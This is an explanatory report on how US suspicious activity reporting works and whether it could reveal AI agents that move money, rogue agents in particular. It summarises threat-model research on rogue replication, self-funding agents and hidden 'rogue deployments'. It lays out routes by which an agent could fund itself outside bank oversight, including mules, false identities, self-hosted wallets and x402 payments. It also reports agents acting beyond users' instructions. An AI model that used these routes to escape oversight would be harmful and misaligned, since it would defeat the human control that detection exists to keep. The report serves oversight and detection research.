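# Suspicious Activity Reports and AI Agents That Handle Money

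## What suspicious activity reports are and why they might record AI agents

A suspicious activity report, or SAR, is a confidential report that a bank or other financial business files with the government when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect certain kinds of illicit activity. In the United States, the reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The duty to file comes from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a 1970 statute that Congress has amended several times. Many other countries call the same document a suspicious transaction report.

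Congress wrote these rules with people in mind, but software now makes payments too. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions toward a goal, such as logging in, buying or paying, without a person directing each step. An agent-run account is a bank, payment or crypto account whose payments are decided by an agent, regardless of whose name is on it. Some agent-run accounts will show unusual activity, and banks may already have reported a few of them without knowing that an agent was deciding the payments. This possibility matters most for rogue agents, which act outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for them. A rogue agent has no owner who could describe what it does, so records that other people keep for other reasons may be the only trace of it.

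### From the bank to the investigator

FinCEN's *SAR Leads to Guilty Plea in Case against Doctor* describes an older, ordinary case in which a bank noticed that a chiropractor had deposited about $9,000 in cash on each of two successive days. Staff looked back over two months and found many cash deposits between $8,300 and $9,500, totaling more than $100,000. The amounts mattered because US banks must file a separate, routine form, the currency transaction report, for cash transactions above $10,000. Splitting up cash to avoid that form is itself a crime, called structuring.

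The bank filed a SAR. The current rule, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, normally gives a bank 30 days after it first detects the facts to file a report with FinCEN, not the local police. The chiropractor's report then went to a SAR review team, a group of law enforcement agencies that meets regularly to review filings and assign leads. IRS criminal investigators lead or sit on such teams in all 94 federal judicial districts, according to the IRS (2026). The local team picked out the report at its monthly meeting, and investigators interviewed the chiropractor a few months later. The chiropractor attributed the deposits to a divorce settlement and said an ex-spouse who had worked in finance had advised keeping each one under $10,000. The investigators also searched the BSA records and found a currency transaction report from almost ten years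 earlier, which confirmed that the chiropractor knew the rule. A federal judge sentenced the chiropractor to eight months in prison and a $30,000 fine.

The bank in this case knew only the pattern of deposits. Investigators learned the reason for them months later because they had someone to ask. An account run by a rogue agent might produce an equally odd pattern, but investigators would find only a person who had lent their identity or had it stolen, or nobody. The old currency transaction report was a routine form that meant little when the bank filed it, but it became evidence a decade later. Reports about agent-run accounts that merely puzzled a bank in 2025 could likewise become useful once someone knows what to look for.

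Most investigations do not start like this one, however. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 11.7% of IRS criminal investigations began with a BSA filing, and about nine in ten of those began with a SAR. Yet IRS investigators searched BSA data in 94% of their cases. So they usually already had a suspect and were looking for what banks had filed about that suspect, a method that works badly when there is no suspect to look up. In one exception, described in FinCEN's *Compilation of Award Recipient & Nominated Cases*, New York investigators started from BSA information about an individual who had sent cryptocurrency to a known terrorist group. They traced that transfer to a whole financing network, and the individual received an 18-year sentence.

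### The reporting system and its size

FinCEN is the American financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives and analyses these reports. Businesses that must file them by law are called reporting institutions. In the United States they include banks, casinos, securities brokers, money transmitters and crypto exchanges that hold or transfer customers' funds.

Most countries have a system of this kind because they have signed up to a common standard from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF (2012) set out the current version in *The FATF Recommendations*, last amended in June 2026. Under Recommendation 20, countries should require financial institutions to report to the FIU when they suspect that funds come from crime or relate to terrorist financing. Under Recommendation 21, countries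 should protect those who report in good faith and forbid them to tell the customer, which is usually called tipping off. Since a 2018 revision, the standard has also covered virtual asset service providers, which exchange, transfer or keep crypto for others. The Recommendations are not law, and each country writes its own rules to fit its legal system, so thresholds, deadlines and the list of reporting institutions differ. FIUs also exchange information across borders through the Egmont Group, which had 182 members in fiscal 2025. That year, FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign units and sent 539 of its own.

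American institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. Around 335,000 registered financial institutions and other filers send FinCEN BSA reports of all kinds, including SARs and, in fiscal 2025, 21.5 million currency transaction reports. The increase in SARs is not evidence of AI agents at work, because FinCEN's review breaks the total down by type of institution and type of suspicious activity, but doesn't separate payments decided by a person from those decided by software. Fiscal 2025 also ended in September 2025, a year before the news that US banks were finding AI agents in their customers' accounts.

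The totals do show that reporting is widespread. A report on a single odd account is one among millions, but reports accumulate, and many can bear on one prosecution. According to FinCEN, the 42 cases that agencies nominated for its eleventh law enforcement awards drew on more than 16,000 BSA reports from over 1,400 institutions.

### Why a rogue agent would need money

An AI agent runs on computers that somebody has to pay for. An agent with no sponsor must therefore earn or otherwise obtain money, or steal the computing.

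This reasoning goes back at least to July 2023, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, proposed a threat model it named autonomous replication and adaptation. As *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) recounts, the agent in this threat model acquires resources, makes copies of itself and adapts to the obstacles it meets. The agent could do this by sending requests to a commercial AI model over the internet, without first stealing the model's files (its weights) from the company that made it. Such an agent would be a paying customer of an AI company and would need a means of payment from the first day.

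Tests of self-replication have included checking whether a model could set up a Bitcoin wallet, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025). The same paper argues that crypto is so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring it is nearly the same as acquiring resources in general. METR returned to the self-replication scenario in 2024 under the name rogue replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work from that year, adds the evolutionary argument that if many copies exist and vary, those that make money more efficiently and evade detection better will replace the others. If that is right, the copies that last longest would also be the most practised at handling money without attracting notice, which would make them harder to find through banks.

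In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say an agent supports itself when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating costs. They list five such costs: running the model, outside tools, cloud servers and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. Nearly all of this money goes to companies, and the revenue comes from customers or victims, so an agent that breaks even deals with people and suppliers who each hold some record of it. An agent tied to one server or account stops when the provider closes it, whatever its balance, so to persist it must start new copies faster than others shut them down. Each copy needs its own server, which adds to the records.

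The sums could be small. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that its maker says costs roughly a dollar an hour to run. Running that model for a week would cost about $168, so the agent's earnings would roughly cover it, although the two figures come from different systems and leave out other costs. At $200 a week, an account would take about half a year to receive $5,000, the amount at which a US bank's duty to report begins. An agent earning this little might never give a bank cause to file a report. To grow, or to run a large model on rented hardware, an agent would have to move much more money.

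*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports laboratory tests in which agents broke into other machines and installed themselves there. The same paper cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute's measure of the ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but no model in its tests tried to copy itself of its own accord. Other agents have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests, usually in situations that prompted it. On whether agents can support themselves financially, Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed, mainly because agents were unreliable over long stretches of work. They expected this to change as models improved and running costs dropped, and agents have become more capable since.

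METR's more recent work points to a gap in the financial argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the group concluded that these agents plausibly had both the ability and a motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without any person knowing. Rogue agents running on the company's own machines, or on computers they had hacked, would pay nobody, so no bank would see anything. Financial records can therefore show only those rogue agents that buy what they need or turn what they take into money.

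### Whose agent is it?

News reports and policy papers often run together three kinds of agent that differ in who answers for them.

A customer's authorised agent acts for the account holder, who might ask it to pay bills or move savings. In October 2026 Shrivastav (2026), in *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts*, relayed a report by the news site Axios that major US banks had found third-party agents in customers' accounts, potentially acting beyond their users' instructions. An agent described as "unauthorised" may be one that the customer invited in but the bank never approved, and CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) refers to customers' "personal" agents. According to Shrivastav, the banks could not easily tell agents from humans or establish whether an agent had the customer's consent.

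A criminal's agent does what a fraudster or money launderer sets it to do. It may write phishing messages, open accounts, pass on the proceeds, and even copy itself from machine to machine on its owner's orders. It is still a tool that somebody controls and profits from, and the police can in principle find that person.

With a rogue agent there is no such person. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* uses "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals. But an agent can be out of control without having its own goals. Qu and colleagues describe a "launch-and-detach" case in which a developer releases an agent with its own crypto wallet, for profit or as an experiment, and then loses interest or disappears. The agent keeps earning and spending to pursue whatever the developer first asked for.

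An agent can also change from one kind to another. If the police arrest a fraudster and the fraudster's agent keeps running, it becomes a rogue agent, though its payments may look exactly as they did before. An agent's activity doesn't show which kind it is, either. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent set up for a harmless purpose could drift into fraud because fraud pays better, while a rogue agent might support itself through honest freelance work. The three kinds differ in who, if anyone, is responsible for the agent, and account records don't show that. The bank sees logins, payees, amounts and a customer's name. Since customers' own agents are likely to be far more common than rogue ones, even a report that correctly identified an AI agent would usually concern an ordinary customer's bill-paying assistant.

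SARs can therefore reveal rogue agents only if they capture agent-run accounts in enough detail for a reader to recognise what was running them. Even then, somebody would have to connect reports that different institutions filed about different names, so it matters who can see such a pattern. The remaining question is why the public doesn't learn the result, whether officials have seen a pattern or have looked and found nothing.

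## How an AI agent gets to use money, and which routes pass an institution that must report

An AI agent cannot open an American bank account in its own name. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to run a customer identification program, a written procedure for establishing who is opening an account, which begins by collecting details that software doesn't have. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a proposed rule that would put a comparable duty on some crypto companies, lists these details as a name, a date of birth, a street address and an identification number, which for a US person is a taxpayer number. A company instead gives its date of formation and its place of business, which can't be a post office box or a virtual office. The institution must then check the details until it can reasonably believe it knows who the customer is.

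An agent that uses money therefore has to work through an account in the name of a person or a company, or do without an account. There are six main routes. A customer can lend an agent a login. A company can let an agent run its finances while a human signs the forms. Someone, perhaps the agent itself, can open an account under a stolen or invented identity. A hired person can hold the account. The agent can use a regulated crypto exchange or the issuer of a stablecoin. Or it can keep its money in a self-hosted wallet, a crypto wallet that no company runs, where whoever holds the keys controls the funds. Only an institution that sees the money can file a SAR, so the route affects whether one can be filed.

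### Accounts that belong to a real customer

Lending an agent a login is the easiest route and probably the most common. The bank has already identified the account holder and still regards that person as its customer when an agent enters the password. The same is true when a customer gives an agent a payment credential. The bank would have the same customer on file however much autonomy the agent had. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, sorts financial agents into four levels of autonomy, from those that only give advice while people make every payment to those that manage money toward broad goals set by people, without asking anyone to approve individual transactions.

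The bank's duty to report covers such an account like any other. If an agent went rogue while it still had a working login, the bank could at least telephone the customer, who could change the password. The agent couldn't rely on the account for long unless the customer ignored it.

Developers are building more of the tools that give agents this kind of access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, examined more than 1,000 publicly listed connectors that let AI models use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new connectors let an agent carry out transfers and trades instead of only reading and analysing data. The institute relied on the public listings and didn't check whether the connectors did what their publishers claimed. A connector can also be listed without any agent using it, so the trend is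 better evidence of what developers expect than of how much money agents move.

A company can also hand its finances to an agent, from sending invoices to paying suppliers, while a human director signs whatever needs a signature. The bank's customer is then the company. The bank must also identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Banks used to have to identify and verify these owners every time a company opened another account, but FinCEN lifted that duty in an order of February 13, 2026. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) explained in *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements* that banks may now limit the check to when a company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on what it was told earlier, and when its own risk-based procedures call for a check. According to the SBA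 Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, FinCEN thought the change unlikely to undermine the system.

FinCEN is probably right as far as agents are concerned. The old check established who owned the company, and it would not have found an agent because a human owner is still the owner when an agent decides every payment. But the order does remove an occasion when bank staff dealt with someone at the company. A company might open its first account under a human bookkeeper and later hand everything to an agent. It can now add accounts without the bank reviewing its ownership again, unless something else prompts a review.

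Company ownership has also become harder to look up. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their owners to FinCEN. On August 11, 2026, FinCEN issued a final rule that permanently lifted this requirement for US companies, according to PwC's *Treasury stablecoin proposal and FinCEN beneficial ownership rule* (2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27. They argue that FinCEN in effect rewrote the statute, according to the law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. Unless they win, an investigator who starts from an odd company account will have to rely mainly on what the bank collected about its owners, possibly years earlier.

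### Invented customers and hired ones

When someone opens an account under a stolen or invented identity, the bank believes its customer is the person named on the form, who is either a victim of identity theft or doesn't exist. A criminal might open the account and turn it over to an agent, or an agent might open it alone. The bank's duty to report is the same in both cases, and if staff discover the false identity, they have a reason to file a report regardless of how the money was used.

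The AI Security Institute has some evidence on whether agents could pass identity checks unaided. Its self-replication scores come from RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that covers skills such as passing the identity checks needed to access financial services. The published rise to 60% is based on 11 of the tests, and two models had scored above 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

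The 60% pools tasks of very different kinds, so it isn't a pass rate for identity checks. The institute also used simplified versions of the real tasks, and it thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. But the results are from summer 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so a check that stopped an agent then may not stop one now.

The checks have also become less reliable. In a letter to regulators, the venture capital firm a16z (2026) wrote that fraudsters now produce nearly perfect false documents, and that collecting documents is poor protection on its own because of deepfakes. The firm invests in stablecoin issuers and was arguing for more freedom in how they verify customers, so it has an interest in saying this. Still, FinCEN had warned financial institutions about deepfake fraud in November 2024.

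On September 8, 2026, FinCEN and the banking regulators published *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials*. It defines a verifiable digital credential as data about a person that carries the issuer's digital signature, works only with a particular device and needs something like a PIN or a fingerprint to activate it. A mobile driving licence from a US state is one example. A bank may accept an unexpired government credential as it would a physical document if the credential shows nationality or residence and has a photograph or a similar safeguard. If the credential comes from a private company, the bank must make sure that the company authenticates people as strictly as the bank would. No bank has to accept either kind, and a bank that does must still weigh any sign of fraud.

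A signed credential should make it harder to open an account under an invented identity, at least at banks that require the credential. But it doesn't affect what happens after the account opens, so someone can honestly prove who they are and hand the account to an agent the same day.

An agent could hire a person to hold an account for it. This person would be a money mule, someone who, knowingly or not, receives and passes on money for someone else. The mule is the bank's actual customer, and the documents pass its checks because they are genuine. The bank must report suspicious activity on the account, and the police can question the mule. But a mule who took the job online may know only a messaging account, and may not know whether a person or an agent was writing from it. If identity checks improve, hired people will become relatively more useful to an agent that can pay them.

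### Exchanges and stablecoin issuers

A crypto exchange that holds customers' funds must file SARs, so using crypto doesn't by itself hide an agent's activity. The exchange's customer is whoever opened the account, so an agent can borrow or fake a name there much as it could at a bank. US rules generally treat such exchanges as money transmitters. FinCEN notes that money transmitters don't have to run a customer identification program, although they must verify identity for certain activity.

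Stablecoins are a harder case because the rules for them are still changing. A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to hold a steady value, usually against a currency such as the dollar. Many issuers already count as money transmitters and must file SARs, as Sidley explains. The GENIUS Act, a US statute that takes effect on January 18, 2027, will treat approved issuers of payment stablecoins as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act and require them to identify their account holders.

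How far those duties reach depends on regulations that FinCEN and other agencies proposed in 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a final stablecoin rule in October. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the rule covers matters such as reserves, redemption and custody, but leaves the money-laundering duties to a separate rulemaking.

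The proposals distinguish two markets. In the primary market, a user deals directly with the issuer, for instance by buying new coins or redeeming old ones for dollars. The secondary market is everything else, such as buying coins on an exchange, sending them to another person or paying a shop from a self-hosted wallet. There, a smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain, records the transfer, and nobody at the issuer takes part. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the April proposal explains that issuers would have to file SARs but would not have to report secondary-market activity. Similarly, under the June proposal on identification, owning a stablecoin or moving it through a smart contract would not make anyone the issuer's customer.

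This leaves out nearly everyone who uses stablecoins. According to a16z, the regulators expect about 50 issuers with an average of 1,000 direct customers each, or 50,000 in all. a16z estimates that there are hundreds of millions of stablecoin users worldwide. An agent that pays its bills in stablecoins would almost certainly not be a direct customer.

The regulators limited the duty for practical reasons. They said that a smart contract doesn't supply the issuer with the information it needs to verify an identity, and that a duty to identify every holder in the world would be nearly impossible to carry out and could cripple the industry. This argument is strong for identity checks but weaker for suspicious activity, because an issuer can watch the pattern of transfers on a public ledger without knowing anyone's name, and an institution can report a pattern even when it can't say who is behind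 it. Monitoring would still be difficult because each issuer would have to cover every transfer of its coin.

However, issuers would need to be able to block and freeze coins in both markets. An issuer might therefore freeze an agent's money under a court order without ever having had a duty to report it.

An agent could enter the primary market by redeeming coins for dollars. The regulators think a redemption could turn a stranger into a customer, and they asked for comments. a16z asked for an exemption for people who redeem coins only occasionally, comparing them to someone who cashes a cashier's check at a bank. It accepted that the issuer would still have to file a SAR on a suspicious redemption. With the exemption, though, the issuer might know less about whom it was reporting.

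Exchanges may also get more duties under an August proposal to extend GENIUS Act liability to them, reported in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026). In PwC's reading, firms that distribute foreign-issued stablecoins will have to confirm that the issuer can block particular wallets or freeze balances when a government orders it. This would make it easier to stop an agent that someone had already identified, but it wouldn't help find one.

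### Self-hosted wallets

Nobody has to become a customer to use a self-hosted wallet. Software generates a pair of keys without anyone filling in a form, and whoever has the secret key can spend the money. This is why Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects agents that trade with one another to appear first in decentralised finance, the lending and trading programs that run on blockchains. These programs already deal with addresses that software controls, whereas in conventional finance software can become a party to a transaction only after account opening, identity checks and decisions about who is liable.

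Some agents already hold wallets of this kind. Mao and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the language model either controls a wallet's private keys directly or has authority to sign for it. The known sums are modest. In March 2026, a proposal for a technical standard for commerce between agents put past transactions on one platform, Virtuals, at over $3 million. That figure is unaudited and does not show how many of the agents had an owner who was paying attention. A single agent may earn far less, like the blogging agent that Qu and colleagues describe.

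Money in a self-hosted wallet returns to a reporting institution when its holder exchanges it for dollars, but an agent may not need to do that. Mao and colleagues explain how an agent can pay for what it needs under x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase started. The agent asks a server for data or computing, the server returns a price and payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request. Neither side has to set up a billing account first. A rogue agent that earned stablecoins could in principle spend them on its own running costs without using a bank.

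The seller, however, has wages and rent to pay, so it will probably convert its takings into dollars through an exchange or a payment company. That company must report suspicious activity, but its customer is the seller. Its staff would see a computing firm with ordinary revenue, in which the agent's payments are mixed with those of the seller's other customers.

Anyone can read the wallet's transactions on a public blockchain, but the transactions don't include a name, and no institution has a duty to look at them.

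In December 2020, FinCEN proposed closing part of this gap by requiring banks and money services businesses, a category that includes money transmitters, to verify customers and file reports when they handle transactions with self-hosted wallets. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* gives the proposed thresholds as $10,000 for reporting and $3,000 for recordkeeping. The crypto industry objected, and the Treasury withdrew the plan in 2024, according to Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets*. In November 2026, FinCEN dropped another plan from about the same time. That plan would have lowered the amount at which firms must collect and pass on identifying information about cross-border payments, and would have applied the requirement to crypto, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

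The plan for self-hosted wallets would have required routine reports even when nobody suspected anything, like the old currency transaction report that became evidence against the chiropractor. Without those reports, FinCEN will usually learn of a transfer between an exchange and a self-hosted wallet only if somebody at the exchange finds it suspicious.

The table sets the routes side by side, with exchanges and stablecoin issuers in separate rows.

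| Route | Whom the institution takes to be its customer | Who must report | Where the money meets a reporting institution again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer lends a login | The account holder | The bank | At the payee's bank |
| A company lets an agent run its finances | The company, with its owners on file | The bank | At the banks of suppliers and clients |
| A stolen or invented identity | The person named on the form | The bank or payment firm | At the payee's bank, or at an exchange if the agent buys crypto |
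| A hired person or money mule | The hired person | That person's bank | Wherever that person sends the money, unless it goes to a self-hosted wallet |
| A regulated crypto exchange | Whoever opened the account | The exchange | At the bank that receives the dollars |
| A stablecoin issuer | Only those who deal with it directly | The issuer, for direct dealings only (under the 2026 proposals) | At an exchange, or when someone redeems the coins |
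| A self-hosted wallet | Nobody | Nobody | When the holder, or a seller the holder has paid, changes the coins into dollars |

### Who is the customer when software transacts?

Wherever an institution is involved, the customer on file is a human being or an organisation, and the law allows for almost nothing else. The June proposal defines a customer as a person that opens a new account. The GENIUS Act's definition of a person includes individuals, partnerships, trusts, estates and cooperatives, but not software.

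The proposed definition covers accounts opened for those who can't open one themselves. If an adult opens an account for a child, or a member opens one for a civic club that isn't a legal person, the customer is the individual who opened it. Regulators had minors and clubs in mind, but by the same reasoning anyone who opened an account for an AI agent would be the customer.

Gong reaches a similar answer from the theory of delegation. The legal principal, the party for whom the agent acts, is still a human or an institution, and the agent only carries out what that party has delegated. The question is then whether each payment stayed within the principal's instructions, so Gong wants markets to be able to establish who authorised an action and what limits applied. One of the tools Gong lists for this is "Know Your Agent", named after the know-your-customer checks that banks already make.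 ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is a technical step in the same direction. Mao and colleagues describe it as giving agents identities and spending limits, and letting smart contracts apply different rules to payments that an agent initiates.

Such schemes suit agents whose owners are willing to register them. A rogue agent has no owner to register it and would have good reason to pass for a human customer. Registration might still help indirectly, because if most legitimate agents carried a label, a bank that found unlabelled software using an account would have more reason to ask about it.

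Treating the human as the customer works less well once that person has stopped directing the agent. In the earlier example, a developer releases an agent and loses interest. If that agent pays its bills from an ordinary bank account in the developer's name, the bank's records are correct, because the developer opened the account and would still pass any identity check. But the records don't show that nobody is deciding the payments any more. Identification rules can't detect this, because they apply when the account opens and the developer lost interest later.

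Ongoing due diligence might reveal that software runs an account. Under the April proposal, stablecoin issuers would have to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship, monitor transactions and update customer information according to risk. FinCEN has proposed largely the same program for existing institutions. As part of this duty, an institution could ask customers whether software runs the account and who is responsible for it, but FinCEN's summary of the duty does not require it to ask.

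## How unusual activity becomes a report

A bank may notice unusual activity in an account without ever asking who or what operates it. The activity leads to a SAR only if someone at the bank investigates it and decides that it meets a legal test. Banks drop most of the unusual activity they notice before that point.

### From monitoring to a decision

US bank examiners use a manual from the FFIEC, a council of financial regulators. The manual's chapter on SARs, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, describes the stages of reporting inside a bank. An alert flags unusual activity, staff investigate it, someone with authority decides whether to file, and the bank writes and sends the report. The bank then monitors whether the activity continues.

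Some alerts start when a teller notices something unusual or a subpoena about a customer arrives. Smaller banks may have staff read daily or monthly lists of cash deposits and large transfers. Large banks usually rely on automated systems that monitor deposits, withdrawals, transfers and ATM transactions. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as flagging cash deposits of about $3,000 that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. Others learn what is normal for an account or a group of similar customers and flag departures from it.

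If an agent took over a retired teacher's account and began trading crypto, the activity would differ sharply from the account's history. But if an agent has run an account since it opened, the history is the agent's own, so similar activity looks normal. The FFIEC manual warns that an account's history can mislead in this way. Its example is a check-cashing business that regularly deposits large sums of cash, when such a business would normally withdraw cash to pay its customers. Comparing an account with those of similar customers could also expose an agent, for example if a freelance writer's account spent nearly all its income on rented computers.

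Many standard filters look for cash, which an agent can't handle without a person's help. An agent's activity would more often show up in monitoring of electronic transfers, if at all.

Banks also collect data about logins and devices, such as the phone and internet address a customer normally uses. These data are more likely than payments to reveal an agent, because a transfer looks the same whoever ordered it. However, a bank may have separate departments for fraud and money laundering, and the fraud staff are more likely to look at logins. The manual tells such banks to keep communication open between the two departments. If the fraud staff recognise software in an account, block it and close the matter, the staff who write SARs may never hear about it.

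An investigator reviewing an alert checks the account records and what the bank knows about the customer, and may search the news and the internet. The bank may also ask the customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, as regulators confirmed in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). An inheritance or the sale of a house often explains a sudden large deposit, and the investigator then closes the alert.

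If nothing explains the activity, the findings go to a person or committee authorized to file a report. The manual calls their decision "an inherently subjective judgment". They don't have to establish which crime is behind the activity, because investigating it is law enforcement's job.

The 30-day deadline for filing starts only when the bank's review gives it reason to think that the activity is suspicious in the legal sense, not when the alert appears. The manual's only guidance on timing is that the review should take a reasonable time, so FinCEN may receive a report months after the payments it describes.

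Banks are beginning to give parts of the review to their own AI agents. Thomson Reuters expects this to cause a surge in SARs over the next two to four years, because institutions would already rather file a report than miss something. One practitioner it quotes thinks there will be more reports but not necessarily better ones. Automated reviewers could notice signs of another AI agent that a tired human would overlook, but only if the bank gives them the login data and instructs them to look for those signs.

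### How many alerts become reports

The best public figures are almost a decade old. The Bank Policy Institute, an association of large banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about one SAR for every 25 alerts. Several alerts can feed into a single SAR, so probably a little more than 4% of alerts contributed to a report.

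Among the surveyed banks that kept track, law enforcement came back with questions about a median of 4% of SARs. If both figures applied to the same typical bank, investigators would have contacted it regarding roughly one alert in 600.

The 4% is best read as the rate at which banks hear back about a SAR. The other reports may still have been read, because investigators can search BSA data without telling the bank, and IRS investigators did so in nearly all their cases in fiscal 2025. The institute represents banks that want lighter duties, so a low figure supports its case.

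The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act and related rules. A 2024 survey by the institute found that a SAR took 21.41 hours on average. That is ten times FinCEN's estimate, which left out steps such as reviewing alerts and turning them into cases, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

For AI agents, the dismissed alerts matter most. Structuring, the splitting of cash that caught the chiropractor, accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks that recorded types, and an agent working alone would produce none of those. Even among the 2.36 million customers the banks rated high-risk, a median of only about 6% were the subject of a SAR. If an agent used an ordinary person's account, that customer would usually not be rated high-risk. The agent's payments might well cause an alert, but if a reviewer found a plausible explanation,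 the bank would send nothing to FinCEN and would keep any record of the unusual payments itself.

### What banks say they can tell

Axios's October 2026 story about agents in customers' accounts, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), relied on unnamed sources. They said customers had generally given their usernames and passwords to agents that the banks had never vetted. This breaks most banks' rules, which require humans to log in to their own accounts. Mills later told CBS News that "a lot of cases" were like this.

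The sources also described stranger cases, in which agents contacted call centers or seemed to act independently of the user's instructions. Many banks couldn't tell whether a user was directing an agent's activity. One bank executive said it was hard to tell agents apart, and hard to distinguish an agent a user had authorised from one that had "gone rogue" and gained access to an account.

Mills's story is good evidence that agents are operating in the accounts and that banks have trouble classifying them, but weak evidence that agents are acting independently. Mills gives no number of cases and no sums of money, and nothing in the story establishes that any of these agents had no person responsible for it. A bank doesn't know what the customer asked the agent to do, and a loose request such as "keep my bills paid" leaves room for transfers that the customer didn't foresee. An agent that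 misreads such a request still has an owner who can switch it off.

Two banks replied on the record. A Chase spokesperson said that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone, which doesn't indicate what the bank has seen. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". According to Axios's sources, Morgan Stanley has begun to block third-party agents, so it may be better able to see them than most banks. But a bank can observe rogue agents only if it can distinguish them from other agents and from customers, which bank executives say is difficult. Morgan Stanley's statement therefore makes an obvious case there less likely, but it is little evidence about whether there has been one that is hard to detect.

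Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, had described the same difficulty four months earlier, at a conference that American Banker covered in June 2026 in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Ward had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that Truist's systems would flag their activity as coming from anyone other than Ward. An agent that uses the customer's phone, internet address and login looks to the bank like the customer.

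Banks still detected some agents, probably mostly those that logged in from unfamiliar servers or used a website in an unusual way, while agents on customers' own devices went unnoticed. If so, the detected agents don't represent the rest. A rogue agent wouldn't normally have access to a customer's phone, so it should be easier to notice than a personal assistant, unless it had also taken over the device.

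Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, told the same conference that a bank needs to confirm that it has the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer intended what the agent did. Better login systems could confirm most of this. The customer's intention is harder to check, and it was the point Axios's sources were unsure about.

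Some companies avoid the problem by giving agents a separate means of access. Robinhood, a stockbroker, began letting agents trade in May 2026. It keeps the agent's money in a separate account, lets the customer set spending limits and provides a button to turn the agent off. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card payments. With such products, the company knows that an agent is acting because the customer has declared it. Most banks allow or plan to allow agents to read account data without moving money, and several restrict other access.

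A bank that blocks an agent at the login page may have nothing it must report, even if it knows more about that agent than about any other that day. The duty to report covers both completed and attempted transactions. The FFIEC manual describes transactions as deposits, withdrawals, transfers, loans and the like, and an agent blocked at login has usually not attempted one.

### The legal test

Secondary sources often confuse the dollar thresholds, partly because banks are subject to more than one rule. The main rule is FinCEN's, in the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers transactions carried out or attempted through the bank that involve at least $5,000, alone or combined with other transactions. The bank must file a report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the transaction falls under at least one of three grounds.

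One ground covers money from illegal activity, and transactions meant to disguise it as part of a plan to break federal law or avoid a reporting requirement. Another covers transactions designed to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's rules, such as structuring. The last covers a transaction that has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or that isn't the sort this customer would normally make. It applies only if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts, including the transaction's background and possible purpose.

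"Has reason to suspect" means a bank can break the rule by overlooking what it should have noticed. A bank may also voluntarily report a suspicious transaction that is below $5,000 or outside the three grounds if it believes the transaction is relevant to a possible violation of law.

Money services businesses have their own rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*, which covers most crypto exchanges and payment firms that count as money transmitters. The threshold is only $2,000, and the rule adds another ground for reporting, use of the business to facilitate crime. A transaction that is merely out of character for the customer doesn't qualify if it has an apparent lawful purpose. If several such businesses handle one transaction, a single report with all the relevant facts is enough.

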